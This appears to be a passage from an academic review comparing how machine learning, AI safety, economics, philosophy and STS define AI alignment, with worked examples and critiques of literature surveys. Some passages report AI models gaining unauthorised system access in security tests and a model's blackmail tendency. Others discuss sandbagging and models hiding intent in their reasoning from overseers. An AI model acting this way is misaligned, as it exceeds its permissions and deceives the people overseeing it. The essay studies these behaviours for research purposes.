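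The three words are hard to apply to the housing chatbot because its answers affect several parties. Explaining how to appeal against an eviction helps the tenant, but the landlord may count the delay as a harm. An honest statement that few appeals succeed might discourage a tenant who would have won. A rater who sees only the text cannot tell how strong the tenant's case is. These difficulties are a stronger argument against using the three words as a definition of alignment than against using them as headings, provided that someone who knows about housing fills in the details.

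Some developers have tried to involve more people in choosing the details. Nahema Marchal and Gabriel, both at Google DeepMind, presented a method called STELA at the workshop. In their study, focus groups of women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos discussed a model's outputs. Researchers turned the discussions into rules, which experts review in the method's next step. The rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

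Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a larger project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and proposed new ones. The researchers kept the rules that had enough support and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own rules. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

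Both projects changed the content of the rules, so it matters whom developers ask. The projects had less effect on who was in charge. Audience members pointed out that a leading AI company had run the first project and that its researchers, rather than the participants, had written the rules. They also worried that keeping only rules with broad support, as Anthropic did, would favour the majority.

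### Twelve diaries of misalignment

Most people who use a language model have never helped to write its rules, but they still have to deal with answers that do not suit their purposes. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied this among people who use language models as research assistants. They recruited 12 participants through their own academic networks, from fields including engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. Some were new to using language models for research and others were experts.

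Two weeks before the workshops, the researchers gave participants a form for keeping a "misalignment diary" of moments when a response did not quite fit the situation. For each moment, participants recorded what they had wanted, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how things turned out.

The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours each, mostly with people from similar disciplines. Each person described two diary entries, and the group discussed what had happened, why it mattered and what value was at stake. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately provided no list of values, but explained that wanting to think critically is a value and preferring blue to brown is not. Each group chose one kind of misalignment and described what it would like instead. Participants then picked images to express how they might achieve this, and designed controls for an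 imaginary interface. One participant compared using a language model to herding goats, some of which wander off for no clear reason.

The diaries recorded mostly specific problems and few abstract ethical violations. Models invented authors, quotations and links. ChatGPT called fixes to some code bulletproof when they did not work. A participant who asked for publications on movements against slavery got mostly American material. Another, who was planning research with vulnerable people, asked for advice on handling distress. The model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would not fit an approach based on lived experience. A few participants reported no misalignment.

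The advice about distress is the best evidence here for the STS view. It uses the right vocabulary and could easily satisfy a rater who had never done such research. The participant recognised the danger because they knew what the study would involve. The invented quotations are weaker evidence because they would be wrong for any user. A developer could test for them without visiting anyone's workplace.

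Participants usually responded by rewording their requests or adding examples. Those with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying, while one participant did not want to learn to write better prompts. Another spent longer giving the model instructions than it would have taken to draw the figure by hand. When they discussed what was at stake, participants often mentioned research integrity and reliability, but also personal commitments such as sustainability and care for others. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict.

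Their imaginary interfaces included a world map showing where the material in an answer came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and daily limits on use. Several groups also treated *not* using the model as a way to achieve alignment. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that users and models construct alignment together during use, and that designers should support this work.

The study had few participants, and they were asked to report failures, so it cannot show how common these problems are. The workshop also included only users, not the vulnerable people in the planned research, who had a great deal at stake in the model's advice.

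Counting non-use as alignment would make a chatbot that everyone had abandoned in disgust as well aligned as one that everyone liked. It seems better to say that people should be *free* to stop using a system, and to treat their reasons for stopping as evidence about the system.

### Values in practice and values on paper

This study is based on the assumption that values take shape as people act, so developers cannot settle them beforehand and store them in a model. The distress example supports this assumption, since "respect lived experience" seems like a good rule in general but not when someone applies it to a person in crisis.

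Evidence from training counts against a stronger version. Kutasov and colleagues made a Claude model much less likely to blackmail people by training it on documents about its constitution and on stories written without blackmail in mind. Written values can therefore affect behaviour in situations the writers did not describe. They also give tenants a standard to appeal to if the housing office's own practice is unfair.

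### Whether a machine can act of its own accord

STS scholars tend to locate agency in people and the networks they form. Some critics go further and call it a misconception that AI could act of its own volition. They see this as a new case of an old habit of treating machines as though they had wills of their own. Marx described the factories of the industrial revolution as monsters with limbs and "demonic power", and in the 1980s people often wrote about personal computers in the active voice. These critics say the average user finds it easier to imagine a mind in a chatbot than to study its algorithms.

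They apply the same criticism to an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, warned of an "out-of-control race" to develop digital minds and asked companies to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. The critics reply that the race is not out of control, because identifiable companies and governments are steering it. Better algorithms and better moral philosophy would not change how much power those companies and governments have.

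This argument combines the claim that AI has no will or consciousness with the claim that it does only what people direct it to do. The first may be true, but the second does not follow from it, because a program without wishes of its own can still do something that none of the people around it chose. The second claim has also become harder to defend since Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests in 2026.

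Defenders of the STS view can point out that people had switched off the safeguards and that security was weak. But if tighter security alone would have prevented the incident, and so would a better-behaved model, then blaming one does not excuse the other. The people responsible for a model may be liable for the harm it causes, but anyone deciding where to use it still needs to know how it behaves.

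Actor-network theory, an older part of STS, handles such cases more easily. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) draws on it to describe forms of agency that emerge when people, technologies, institutions and materials come together in a network. On this view, an AI system can contribute to an outcome whether or not it has a will. The theory does not determine how much the system contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare different models in the same arrangement, and the same model in different arrangements.

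### Rogue machines and responsible firms

Vertesi and colleagues worry that talk of dangerous machines protects the firms that build them. They call AI safety a "decoy" because it draws attention away from a small group of companies and investors gathering wealth, infrastructure and political influence. Such decoys can be created deliberately by companies or accidentally by well-meaning critics. If the main danger is a superintelligence that might destroy humanity, AI companies can present themselves as the people best placed to prevent it and keep building AI. Vertesi and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to "operate as if these risks are existential".

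The worry is reasonable, because when a company reports that its model broke into a computer system, readers may well spend more time wondering about the model's motives than about who switched off the safeguards.

As a general theory, though, it does not easily account for people who fear autonomous machines and want the companies to stop. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, and MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit development. Either would cost the companies a great deal. Vertesi and colleagues could answer that these warnings still advertise the products' power. But they also argue that regulation and public participation can serve the industry. If nearly every form of opposition helps the companies, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against the theory.

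Researchers could test the narrower claim that work on AI safety takes attention from work on everyday harms. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the view of advanced AI as the key to solving all social problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. These comparisons suggest an imbalance, but they do not show that the claim is true. Testing it would require following funding and news coverage over several years. The claim would look much stronger if money for studying everyday harms fell as money for AI safety rose than if both rose together.

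### What success would look like

For an STS scholar, no score for the model alone could show that the housing office's system is aligned. The arrangement would succeed if tenants could recognise the chatbot's mistakes, get someone to correct them, influence its rules and refuse to use it without losing access to help. It would also have to be clear who was responsible when something went wrong.

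The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen has proposed a single measure of alignment that covers social arrangements as well as machines. It scores any two entities, from large molecules to the biosphere, between 0 (complete misalignment) and 1 (complete alignment). Dori-Hacohen told the Stanford workshop that the framework is purely descriptive and treats neither alignment nor misalignment as good or bad. A high score therefore does not prove success. Tenants fighting an unfair landlord, for example, would presumably score low with that landlord, and giving in would raise the score without making them better off.

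The housing office could measure smaller things, such as complaints, but it would have to interpret them carefully. A drop in complaints would not necessarily mean that the chatbot had improved. Suppose tenants made 40 complaints a month in the first year and 10 a month in the second, but a random sample of conversations, checked against the housing rules, suggests that the chatbot gave about 100 wrong answers a month in both years. The chatbot is as accurate as before, but the office now finds out about fewer of its mistakes, probably because tenants used to complain by phone.

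The office could also record how long it takes to correct a mistake and how many of the tenants' suggestions it adopts. Vertesi and colleagues argue that public participation often leaves the most important decisions untouched, such as where the money goes, so these measures would probably not satisfy them. A more demanding test would be to list the decisions tenants had the power to change and check whether these included getting rid of the chatbot.

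The office could use these measures to compare one year with another, or its own arrangement with another city's, but it could not simply add them into a total. Closing the phone line might be bad for tenants and good for taxpayers, and somebody would have to decide how much each loss or gain should count. The measures also depend on where the office draws the boundary of the system. The figures it collects would not show how the company that built the model treats its raters.

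## What reviews of the alignment literature find

Most researchers who use the word "alignment" never publish a definition of it, so the well-known definitions may not be typical. Several teams have tried to find out what ordinary alignment papers assume. Some answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, some sorted papers by topic, and one traced which researchers had co-written papers.

### Ninety-four papers about values

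In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment papers take human values to be. They began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations: a 2017 paper on using people's comparisons to train programs, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and Anthropic's two early papers on helpful and harmless assistants. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited this work and met a criterion based on "value alignment". They sorted these by citations, discarded papers that used the term only in passing, and kept 94. Limited time also restricted the sample size.

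Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions, most of which offered a choice of two answers or "not applicable". After a first reading, the team added a question about whether a paper defined values at all, because so few did.

Treating values as *measurable* means assuming that researchers can record them as data with little loss. A *thin* description puts a value in a form that can be used in calculations, such as a respectfulness score from 1 to 5. A *thick* one describes how people live by the value in a particular society, such as how a family shows respect to a grandmother at dinner.

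| Question | Result | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% |
| Does it use preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Does it maximise utility? | 87% do | 84% |
| Does it identify whose values it means? | 91% name no particular group | 80% |
| Is its description thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
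| Are values fixed or changing? | 53% fixed | 51% |

The rubric also covered whether a paper recognises one basic value, such as happiness, or several. Smart and colleagues give no percentage for this in their text, and their annotators agreed on it only 54% of the time.

Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many human raters they used. Most of these used fewer than 100, though one used 13,000. Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the papers with human raters did not state the number. The two figures cannot both be counts of papers, because if 29 papers were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the 94 reviewed. The charts combine all the annotators' answers, so some of the percentages may be shares of answers instead of papers. Other papers in the sample replaced people with language models or simulated humans, often because real raters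 were slow, expensive or unreliable.

Smart and colleagues put the average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the figures in their own table average about 70%. Even 75% is less impressive than it sounds. If two annotators each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers, they would agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

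κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.24, close to the 0.22 that Smart and colleagues report.

The main finding still holds after this correction, but it is weaker. If the 79% counts annotators' answers, both annotators found no definition in about two thirds of the papers and disagreed about another quarter. The results on thick descriptions and changing values are much less reliable, since the annotators agreed on only about half the papers.

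Some papers can reasonably leave alignment undefined. A paper on making a training method cheaper, for example, does not need a theory of values. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper that assumes a superhuman research model can be aligned without first solving hard philosophical questions about values. That assumption fits the definition given by Christiano, who deliberately leaves such questions for later. Criticizing a missing definition is fairer when a paper promises alignment with human values and then measures only which of two answers a few raters prefer.

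### What the four starting papers made likely

The choice of starting papers strongly affected the results about preferences and utility. All four concern learning from people's judgements, so many papers cite them because they use a similar method. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the 87% for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because RLHF relies on a reward. They also find that "helpful, honest and harmless" dominates the sample, but two of the four starting papers had made that phrase popular. If they had started from Gabriel's article on values and alignment and asked the same questions, they would probably have found far more principles.

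Smart and colleagues also conclude that anyone who optimises preferences must believe that values are individual, fixed and reducible to a single utility function. But a teacher can mark an essay out of 20 without believing that good writing has only one quality. The mark may still do harm if students write only for it, just as a reward may do harm if it leaves out a minority's tastes. The 82% is therefore better evidence of a shared method than of a shared belief in preferentism.

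These papers still matter more than 94 randomly chosen papers would, because their methods shaped products that a great many people use. If the researchers behind such methods seldom explain what they mean by values, that is a serious problem. But the result doesn't extend to economists, philosophers or STS scholars, whose work the sample was unlikely to include.

### From 37,260 papers to 281

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched the ACL Anthology for work on "sociotechnical alignment", by which they mean making AI behaviour socially desirable. The Anthology is an archive of publications from the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose members study how computers process language.

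They started with 37,260 entries from 2022 to August 2025. Their main text describes these as abstracts, but their appendix counts 34,135 entries with an abstract in English. They narrowed the collection in four steps:

- They kept 1,089 papers that matched at least two search words, from a list that included "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences".
- A program grouped these by topic, and they removed groups on other subjects, such as medicine and translation, which left 790.
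- Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment.
- They set aside 206 papers with a purely technical focus and 10 that went beyond text, which left 281.

The students then labelled what researchers were trying to align in each paper. Dönmez and Falenska use "alignment target" for the behaviour that researchers want from a system, such as safety or factual accuracy, and "normative concept" for the standard behind it, such as values or social norms. Gabriel's six targets, which include intentions and interests, are normative concepts in this scheme.

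The students labelled 69 papers, about a quarter of the total, "underspecified" because their abstracts did not clearly state a target. This was the most common label, followed by safety with 62 papers and culture with 33. Some of the underspecified papers may state a target later, since a 150-word abstract has little room for definitions. But an abstract ought to state the paper's aim, so the figure is still a fair sign of vagueness.

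The students had practised on 100 papers. Their average kappa on whether a paper was about alignment rose from 0.55 in the first 50 to 0.80 in the second 50, after they had discussed their disagreements. The second figure is much higher than the agreement on most of Smart and colleagues' questions, though the students were answering an easier question. It doesn't measure agreement on the target labels.

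In a separate analysis, a program sorted the 281 papers by the words in their abstracts. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences. Another 45 concerned bias, 32 safety, and 66 values, morals or culture. Some of those 66 relied on established theories from psychology. Others used "values" to mean things as different as written statements, ranked lists of rules and patterns in a model's internal activity. This range fits Kirk and colleagues' description of "alignment" as an empty signifier.

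Preferences account for 27% of this sample and 82% of Smart and colleagues' sample. The two figures are compatible because the program gave each paper only one main theme. A paper that used preference data to make a model safer could therefore count as a safety paper, while Smart and colleagues' annotators would have recorded it as using preferences.

It is hard to tell whether the 27% is too high or too low. Searching for "feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences" favours papers on preference training, but setting aside 206 technical papers probably removed many papers of that kind. The search would also have missed any paper on fairness that used none of the search words. Dönmez and Falenska warn that other research communities may define alignment differently. Their archive covers the part of AI research closest to language models and contains little economics or moral philosophy.

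### Who writes papers with whom

If groups of researchers rarely work together, they might keep different definitions without noticing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for such a split between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

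They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking those who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. If equal numbers of safety and ethics authors chose co-authors at random, about half of their collaborations would be within a camp.

The labels make this result hard to interpret. A paper counts as pure safety if all its matching terms are safety terms, as pure ethics if they are all ethics terms, and as mixed otherwise. Authors get their labels the same way, from all their papers together. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Any collaboration across the divide must involve a mixed author. Since 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, the 83.1% depends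 heavily on how the calculation treats them.

Co-authors' labels also depend partly on the papers they wrote together. If two people write a paper about reward hacking, it moves both of their labels towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference for co-authors from the same camp, so the comparison can't separate the two. It would be better to label each author in a pair using only papers the two had not written together.

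They also measured the distance between authors, counting co-authors as one step apart, a co-author's co-author as two steps away, and so on. The table shows the share of pairs within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is some evidence of separation. But within five steps, an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety author than to another ethics author. This looks more like a fairly close-knit safety group and a scattered ethics group than two closed camps. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups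 was no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure and would exist without a divide between safety and ethics.

Even a clear split between the two groups would not show that their ideas are incompatible. Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers, not citations, and they accept that this measures social and institutional separation. A safety researcher can read an ethics paper, agree with it and cite it without meeting its authors. Two co-authors can also mean different things by "aligned". Roytburg and Miller say safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a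 problem of justice, but they base this on their reading of the two literatures, not on the co-authorship network.

### What two large surveys count as alignment

Authors of a general survey have to decide what belongs in the field before they can describe it. In their 2023 survey *AI Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition. They organise the subject around four properties of an aligned system, which they abbreviate as RICE:

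- *robustness*, which means working reliably in varied situations and under attack;
- *interpretability*, which means that people can understand the system's reasoning;
- *controllability*, which means that people can direct the system and step in when necessary;
- *ethicality*, which means respecting moral standards and a society's values.

Ji and colleagues divide alignment into forward alignment, which trains a system, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about the system and governs its use. Findings from backward alignment guide the next round of training. This framework covers much that a definition based on ratings leaves out. For example, a law that requires independent audits counts as alignment work, though it changes nothing inside a model.

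The inclusion of interpretability is more questionable. Under Christiano's definition, an assistant that is trying to help is aligned even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Requiring interpretability confuses being aligned with being able to show it. Ji and colleagues partly answer this by calling the four properties intermediate objectives. That makes RICE a sensible list of things to work on, but a poor test of whether a particular system is aligned.

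The survey is also inconsistent about misuse. When discussing robustness, Ji and colleagues write that an aligned language model should refuse harmful requests. When discussing the limits of the field, they suggest that malicious use might not be a failure of alignment, because the system is doing what its user intends. The principal has changed from society to the user, so a model that helps a terrorist is misaligned in the first discussion and arguably aligned in the second.

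They write from the standpoint of "human governors and designers", so the people a system affects appear mostly as sources of values and feedback. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) gives those people a larger role. It reviews 411 papers from machine learning, language processing and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), chosen from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024.

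Shen and colleagues define alignment to include both the familiar effort to fit AI to people and "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. On this definition, a course that taught tenants to spot a housing chatbot's mistakes would be alignment work. It would not obviously improve any of the four RICE properties, since the chatbot would stay the same.

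The weak point in Shen and colleagues' definition is the word "adapt", which covers both a tenant who learns to check every deadline the chatbot gives and one who gives up on appeals. Shen and colleagues clearly favour the first kind of response, since they want more research on auditing AI and on teaching people to use it critically, but their definition still needs a standard for telling good adaptation from resignation. That standard could come from the values they take as the goal of alignment, provided that these are not simply whatever people have come to accept.

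Shen and colleagues also listed 69 human values, based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and looked for papers on each. They found work on honesty, fairness and privacy, but none on loyalty or protecting the environment. This adds to Smart and colleagues' result because researchers can be precise about one value, such as honesty, in a paper that never defines "values" in general.

Shen and colleagues found that researchers who train language models mostly collect ratings, rankings and written comments. Those who study people using AI also work with sketches, gestures and other signals, but rarely study the ratings that training depends on. A review of only training papers would therefore miss many of the ways people express what they want.

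The review by Shen and colleagues concentrates on language models and analyses their outputs rather than their internal workings. It lists the danger of a system adopting the wrong objective as a challenge for the field, but its scope excludes much of the research that looks for such objectives inside a model. Ji and colleagues put that research under interpretability.

### What a fairer sample would need

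Reviewers comparing definitions across fields would first have to look where each field publishes. A sample drawn only from conferences would miss Christiano's definition, which appeared in a blog post, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is a company document. Reviewers could ask a few people in each field to name starting works, then follow citations from those works.

Searching for the word "alignment" can also miss relevant work, because economists may write about agency costs instead and STS scholars may avoid a word they associate with AI companies. To include such work, reviewers must first decide what alignment is. They could keep two samples, one of works that use the word and one of works that ask how an AI system should serve or answer to people. Comparing the results would show how much the findings depend on the vocabulary.

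A review should also report its results separately for each field, because machine learning researchers publish so much that their papers would dominate a combined figure. Suppose a sample contained 900 machine learning papers, 80% of which relied on preferences, and 100 philosophy papers, 10% of which did. The combined figure would be 73%, which would describe neither field and hide the difference the review was meant to find.

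Reviewers from several fields would need to read whole papers and record each use of "aligned", since an author may define it one way in the introduction and test something else. They should publish how closely they agreed on each question, as Smart and colleagues did. The sample would also need to be recent. The papers Smart and colleagues reviewed stop in 2024, and none of the other reviews goes beyond 2025, so these reviews cannot show how far the newer interest in written constitutions has reduced the reliance on preferences.

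Even that sample would show only how often researchers use each definition. To find out whether the definitions conflict, reviewers would have to apply them to the same cases. For example, they could ask readers from each field whether the shopping agent that chose the more expensive of two offers is aligned by a given paper's definition. If two definitions always led to the same answer, they would differ mostly in wording.

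## Where the definitions give opposite verdicts

The fields' definitions of "aligned" do not all pick out the same systems, as an invented example shows, so choosing between them is more than a matter of taste.

A lender offers two loans, Basic and Plus. It instructs an AI assistant to answer applicants' questions politely and truthfully, and to recommend Plus to everyone who qualifies. The assistant follows these instructions, and raters who read a sample of its conversations approve of 92% of its answers. Over a year it steers 600 applicants to Plus who would otherwise have taken Basic. Compared with Basic, each of these loans is worth €60 more to the lender and €120 less to the borrower, so the lender gains €36,000 in total and the borrowers lose €72,000.

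### One assistant, five answers

A machine learning engineer who judges by ratings would call the assistant aligned, and more so than an earlier version with 85% approval. This judgment assumes raters can see everything important in the text. They see a clear and courteous recommendation, but not the better loan the applicant missed. If the lender showed them the terms of both loans, approval might fall sharply, even though the assistant's answers would be the same.

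For an AI safety researcher using Christiano's definition, the answer depends on who H is. The assistant is trying to do what the lender wants, so it is aligned with the lender but not with the applicants, most of whom don't want a worse loan. The definition assumes that the assistant has an aim stable enough to identify and that somebody has already chosen H. If the lender had asked for suitable recommendations but the assistant had learned in training to sell as many Plus loans as it could, it would be misaligned with the lender too, even if the lender was happy with the profits.

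Economists could call the assistant directly aligned with its operator but not socially aligned. The steering costs the lender and borrowers a combined €36,000, so the lender could not fully compensate the borrowers even by giving them its whole gain. This calculation assumes that a euro counts the same whoever has it. If the lender gained €120 on each loan and the borrower lost €60, the total would rise by €36,000, and an economist who only added up money would approve of the steering.

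The reversed figures would not change the verdict of a philosopher who follows Gabriel and Keeling. Applicants treat the assistant as a source of advice, so the lender would have to justify the assistant's recommendations to them, and they don't have to accept the lender's higher earnings as a reason. The philosopher assumes a standard independent of what the lender wants, and people disagree about what that standard is. Someone who thinks adults have no complaint about a contract they have read and signed might find nothing wrong with the assistant.

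An STS scholar would want to know more about the lender. The arrangement might serve applicants tolerably well if they can easily compare the two loans, switch within a month at no cost and get bad advice corrected, but it does not if they can do none of this. The scholar's judgment could differ between these cases even though the assistant would write the same text in both, because the scholar counts the sales targets, the complaints office and the regulator as part of the system.

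| Field | Agent | Principal | What stands for values | Test | Verdict on the lender's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The model, as a producer of text | In practice, the raters and the developer who instructs them | Choices between answers | Do raters approve? | Aligned |
| AI safety | A system that is trying to do something | H, the operator | What H wants | What is the system trying to do, including when nobody is watching? | Aligned with the lender, misaligned with the applicants |
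| Economics | A party that responds to incentives or pursues a reward | The operator, or everyone affected | Utility or welfare | Does the principal, or society, do better? | Directly aligned, socially misaligned |
| Philosophy | A system whose conduct needs justifying | Everyone with a claim | Principles from a fair process | Could people justify its conduct to those it affects? | Misaligned, on most views of what lenders owe applicants |
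| STS | The model together with the people and rules around it | The people who live with the results | Values that people work out in practice | Can those people understand, correct and refuse the system? | Misaligned, unless applicants have a real way out |

An assistant can be "aligned with the lender" and "not aligned with the borrowers" without contradiction, because the two descriptions concern different parties. Problems arise when the lender advertises the assistant as "aligned" without saying with whom. They also arise when an engineer has to decide whether to change the assistant, because she cannot both follow the lender's instructions and spare the borrowers their loss.

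Großmann separates two senses of "misalignment" that people often confuse: departing from a target that somebody has specified, and causing harm. The lender's assistant is misaligned only in the second sense, because it causes harm while keeping to its target. An assistant that ignored its instructions and recommended the better loan would be misaligned only in the first, since it would harm no borrower. Großmann prefers the first sense. Researchers can test a claim of misalignment in that sense, but the borrowers can no longer use the word for their complaint and have to say instead that the lender chose a bad target.

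### Three ideals within machine learning

Jha and colleagues argue that similar conflicts arise in research, where work that improves a system by one standard may make it worse by another. They describe three ideals that researchers call "AI alignment".

| Ideal | What researchers try to align | With what | A system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure on a particular task | What developers intend | Its output falls short of the most competent output in some respect |
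| Social judiciousness | AI in the settings where people use it | A standard from outside the company | Its output creates, continues or worsens undesirable trends in society |
| Takeover avoidance | The target that a very capable future system optimises for | Any target that does not involve a takeover | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

The ideals only partly match the five fields. Task reliability is close to the engineers' definition and takeover avoidance comes from AI safety, but social judiciousness could cover an economist's concern about total welfare, a philosopher's about claims and an STS scholar's about institutions. Takeover avoidance is also defined more broadly than its name suggests. The lender's assistant will never take over anything, but if it is trying to sell people worse loans, it fails this ideal because it is optimising for an undesirable effect.

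Social judiciousness can fail in two ways that need different remedies. A model may reproduce the bias or gaps in its data (*training data conservatism*), or powerful people may use it for their own ends (*malicious use*). For example, researchers found racial bias in some companies' face recognition software, including software from IBM, which had tested face recognition with the New York police. More varied photographs could correct the bias, but they could also make the software more effective for a police force that was already watching some communities too closely.

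### Reducing false statements

Language models sometimes make false statements with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Reducing hallucination makes a model more reliable and, from the standpoint of social judiciousness, spreads less misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that people who care most about AI takeover may object unless developers also add specific countermeasures. A model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent, and if it also understands its own situation better, it may be better at deceiving its overseers or at *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

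The definitions disagree because they assume different causes of harm. Some focus on systems that do their job badly, such as a biased policing program, and others on systems that are very good at something people do not want, such as one that takes over.

Whether fewer false statements make a takeover more likely probably depends on how developers reduce them. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 30, getting 10 right and 20 wrong. Developers could train it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, which would leave 70 right answers and no false ones. Or they could teach it more facts, so that it got 95 right and 5 wrong. The extra facts might help a deceptive system mislead people. Saying "I don't know" seems much less useful for deception, although a model that can identify which questions it can't answer has learned something about itself.

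Jha and colleagues give no measurements that would settle this and leave it to future research, along with the question of whether understanding its own situation better makes a model more able to sandbag. Their main example therefore shows only a possible conflict.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, from 2025, made more false statements on a test of questions about people than the earlier GPT-4.5 did. Jha and colleagues use this to show how a model can get better at tasks such as mathematics while getting worse at avoiding errors. They call the first kind of progress *positive alignment*, which means having the properties developers want, and the second *negative alignment*, which means lacking the properties they don't want. The two are logically equivalent, because a model that does only what we want does nothing we don't want. But in practice, developers can check whether a model solves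 a set of problems, while nobody can list every way it might go wrong.

The other example concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Training a model to keep this reasoning free of anything objectionable makes the text look better, but it may cause the model "to hide its intent". This is the most convincing conflict between task reliability and takeover avoidance, because the training that improves the text also removes evidence developers would need to discover a bad aim. Developers can avoid this conflict by not training on the written reasoning.

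A single concern can lead to opposite verdicts. A researcher worried about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over their society to AI systems, could want models to contradict users more, since constant flattery may cut people off from reality, or less, since a company whose product overrules people's beliefs has a great deal of power.

Jha and colleagues compare the three ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of one object. This comparison seems too strong for most of their examples, because a model could be accurate, good for society and uninterested in taking over at the same time. Their examples show that moving a model towards one ideal can move it away from another, even if it could eventually meet both. The lender's assistant fits the comparison better, because no assistant could do what this lender wants without leaving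 the applicants worse off. That conflict comes from the lender's aims and would disappear if the lender wanted people to have suitable loans.

### Their replies to objections

Jha and colleagues answer two possible objections. The first is that people who disagree about alignment merely have different values. Jha and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who ignore the danger must think it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This is persuasive, though people who agree on how likely a takeover is can still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. The second objection is that one broad concept covers all three ideals. They reply that no single ideal can unite the three if the same piece of work advances one and sets back another. This reply is weaker, because health is a single ideal even though a drug can help the heart while harming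 the liver.

They give more weight to the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some projects serve several ideals, such as removing dangerous or biased material from training data and having outsiders test models. But tests vary widely, and an official who does not know the differences may order a test of whether a model can copy itself when the real concern is racial bias. They conclude that anyone who believes the ideals are broadly compatible needs to argue for it, and they say they have found no such argument in print. Anyone who believes that serious conflicts are common also needs to argue for it, and a handful of examples is not enough.

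The remaining objection is that a claim about research priorities needs data, such as surveys or citation counts. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers must know what the ideals are before they can measure conflicts between them. That is right, but it only explains why the evidence is missing.

### Present harms and speculative ones

The best-known dispute over these ideals is between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause documented harm. AI safety grew partly out of concern about machines that do not exist yet. Jha and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called fears of takeover "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender, who called them "nonsense". Other critics say speculative risks distract people from concrete harms. Many safety researchers expect future systems to be competent where today's are not,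 so they think it reasonable to study dangers that nobody can observe yet.

Jha and colleagues think the two sides differ only in how much they speculate. A researcher who explains a biased program in terms of patriarchy or racial capitalism also uses theory to find harms that ordinary technical work would miss. Even the borrowers' €72,000 loss is partly speculative, because it depends on what 600 people would have chosen without the assistant's advice. But a regulator could check that by offering some applicants neutral advice and comparing their choices, while nobody can run a similar trial of a takeover.

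The quarrel is partly about the word. If alignment means preventing a takeover, a researcher who makes lending fairer is not working on it and may miss out on funding for "alignment". But agreeing on a definition would not end the quarrel. Someone whose only standard was social judiciousness would still have to decide how likely a takeover is and how much attention it deserves, because a takeover would be a very undesirable trend in society.

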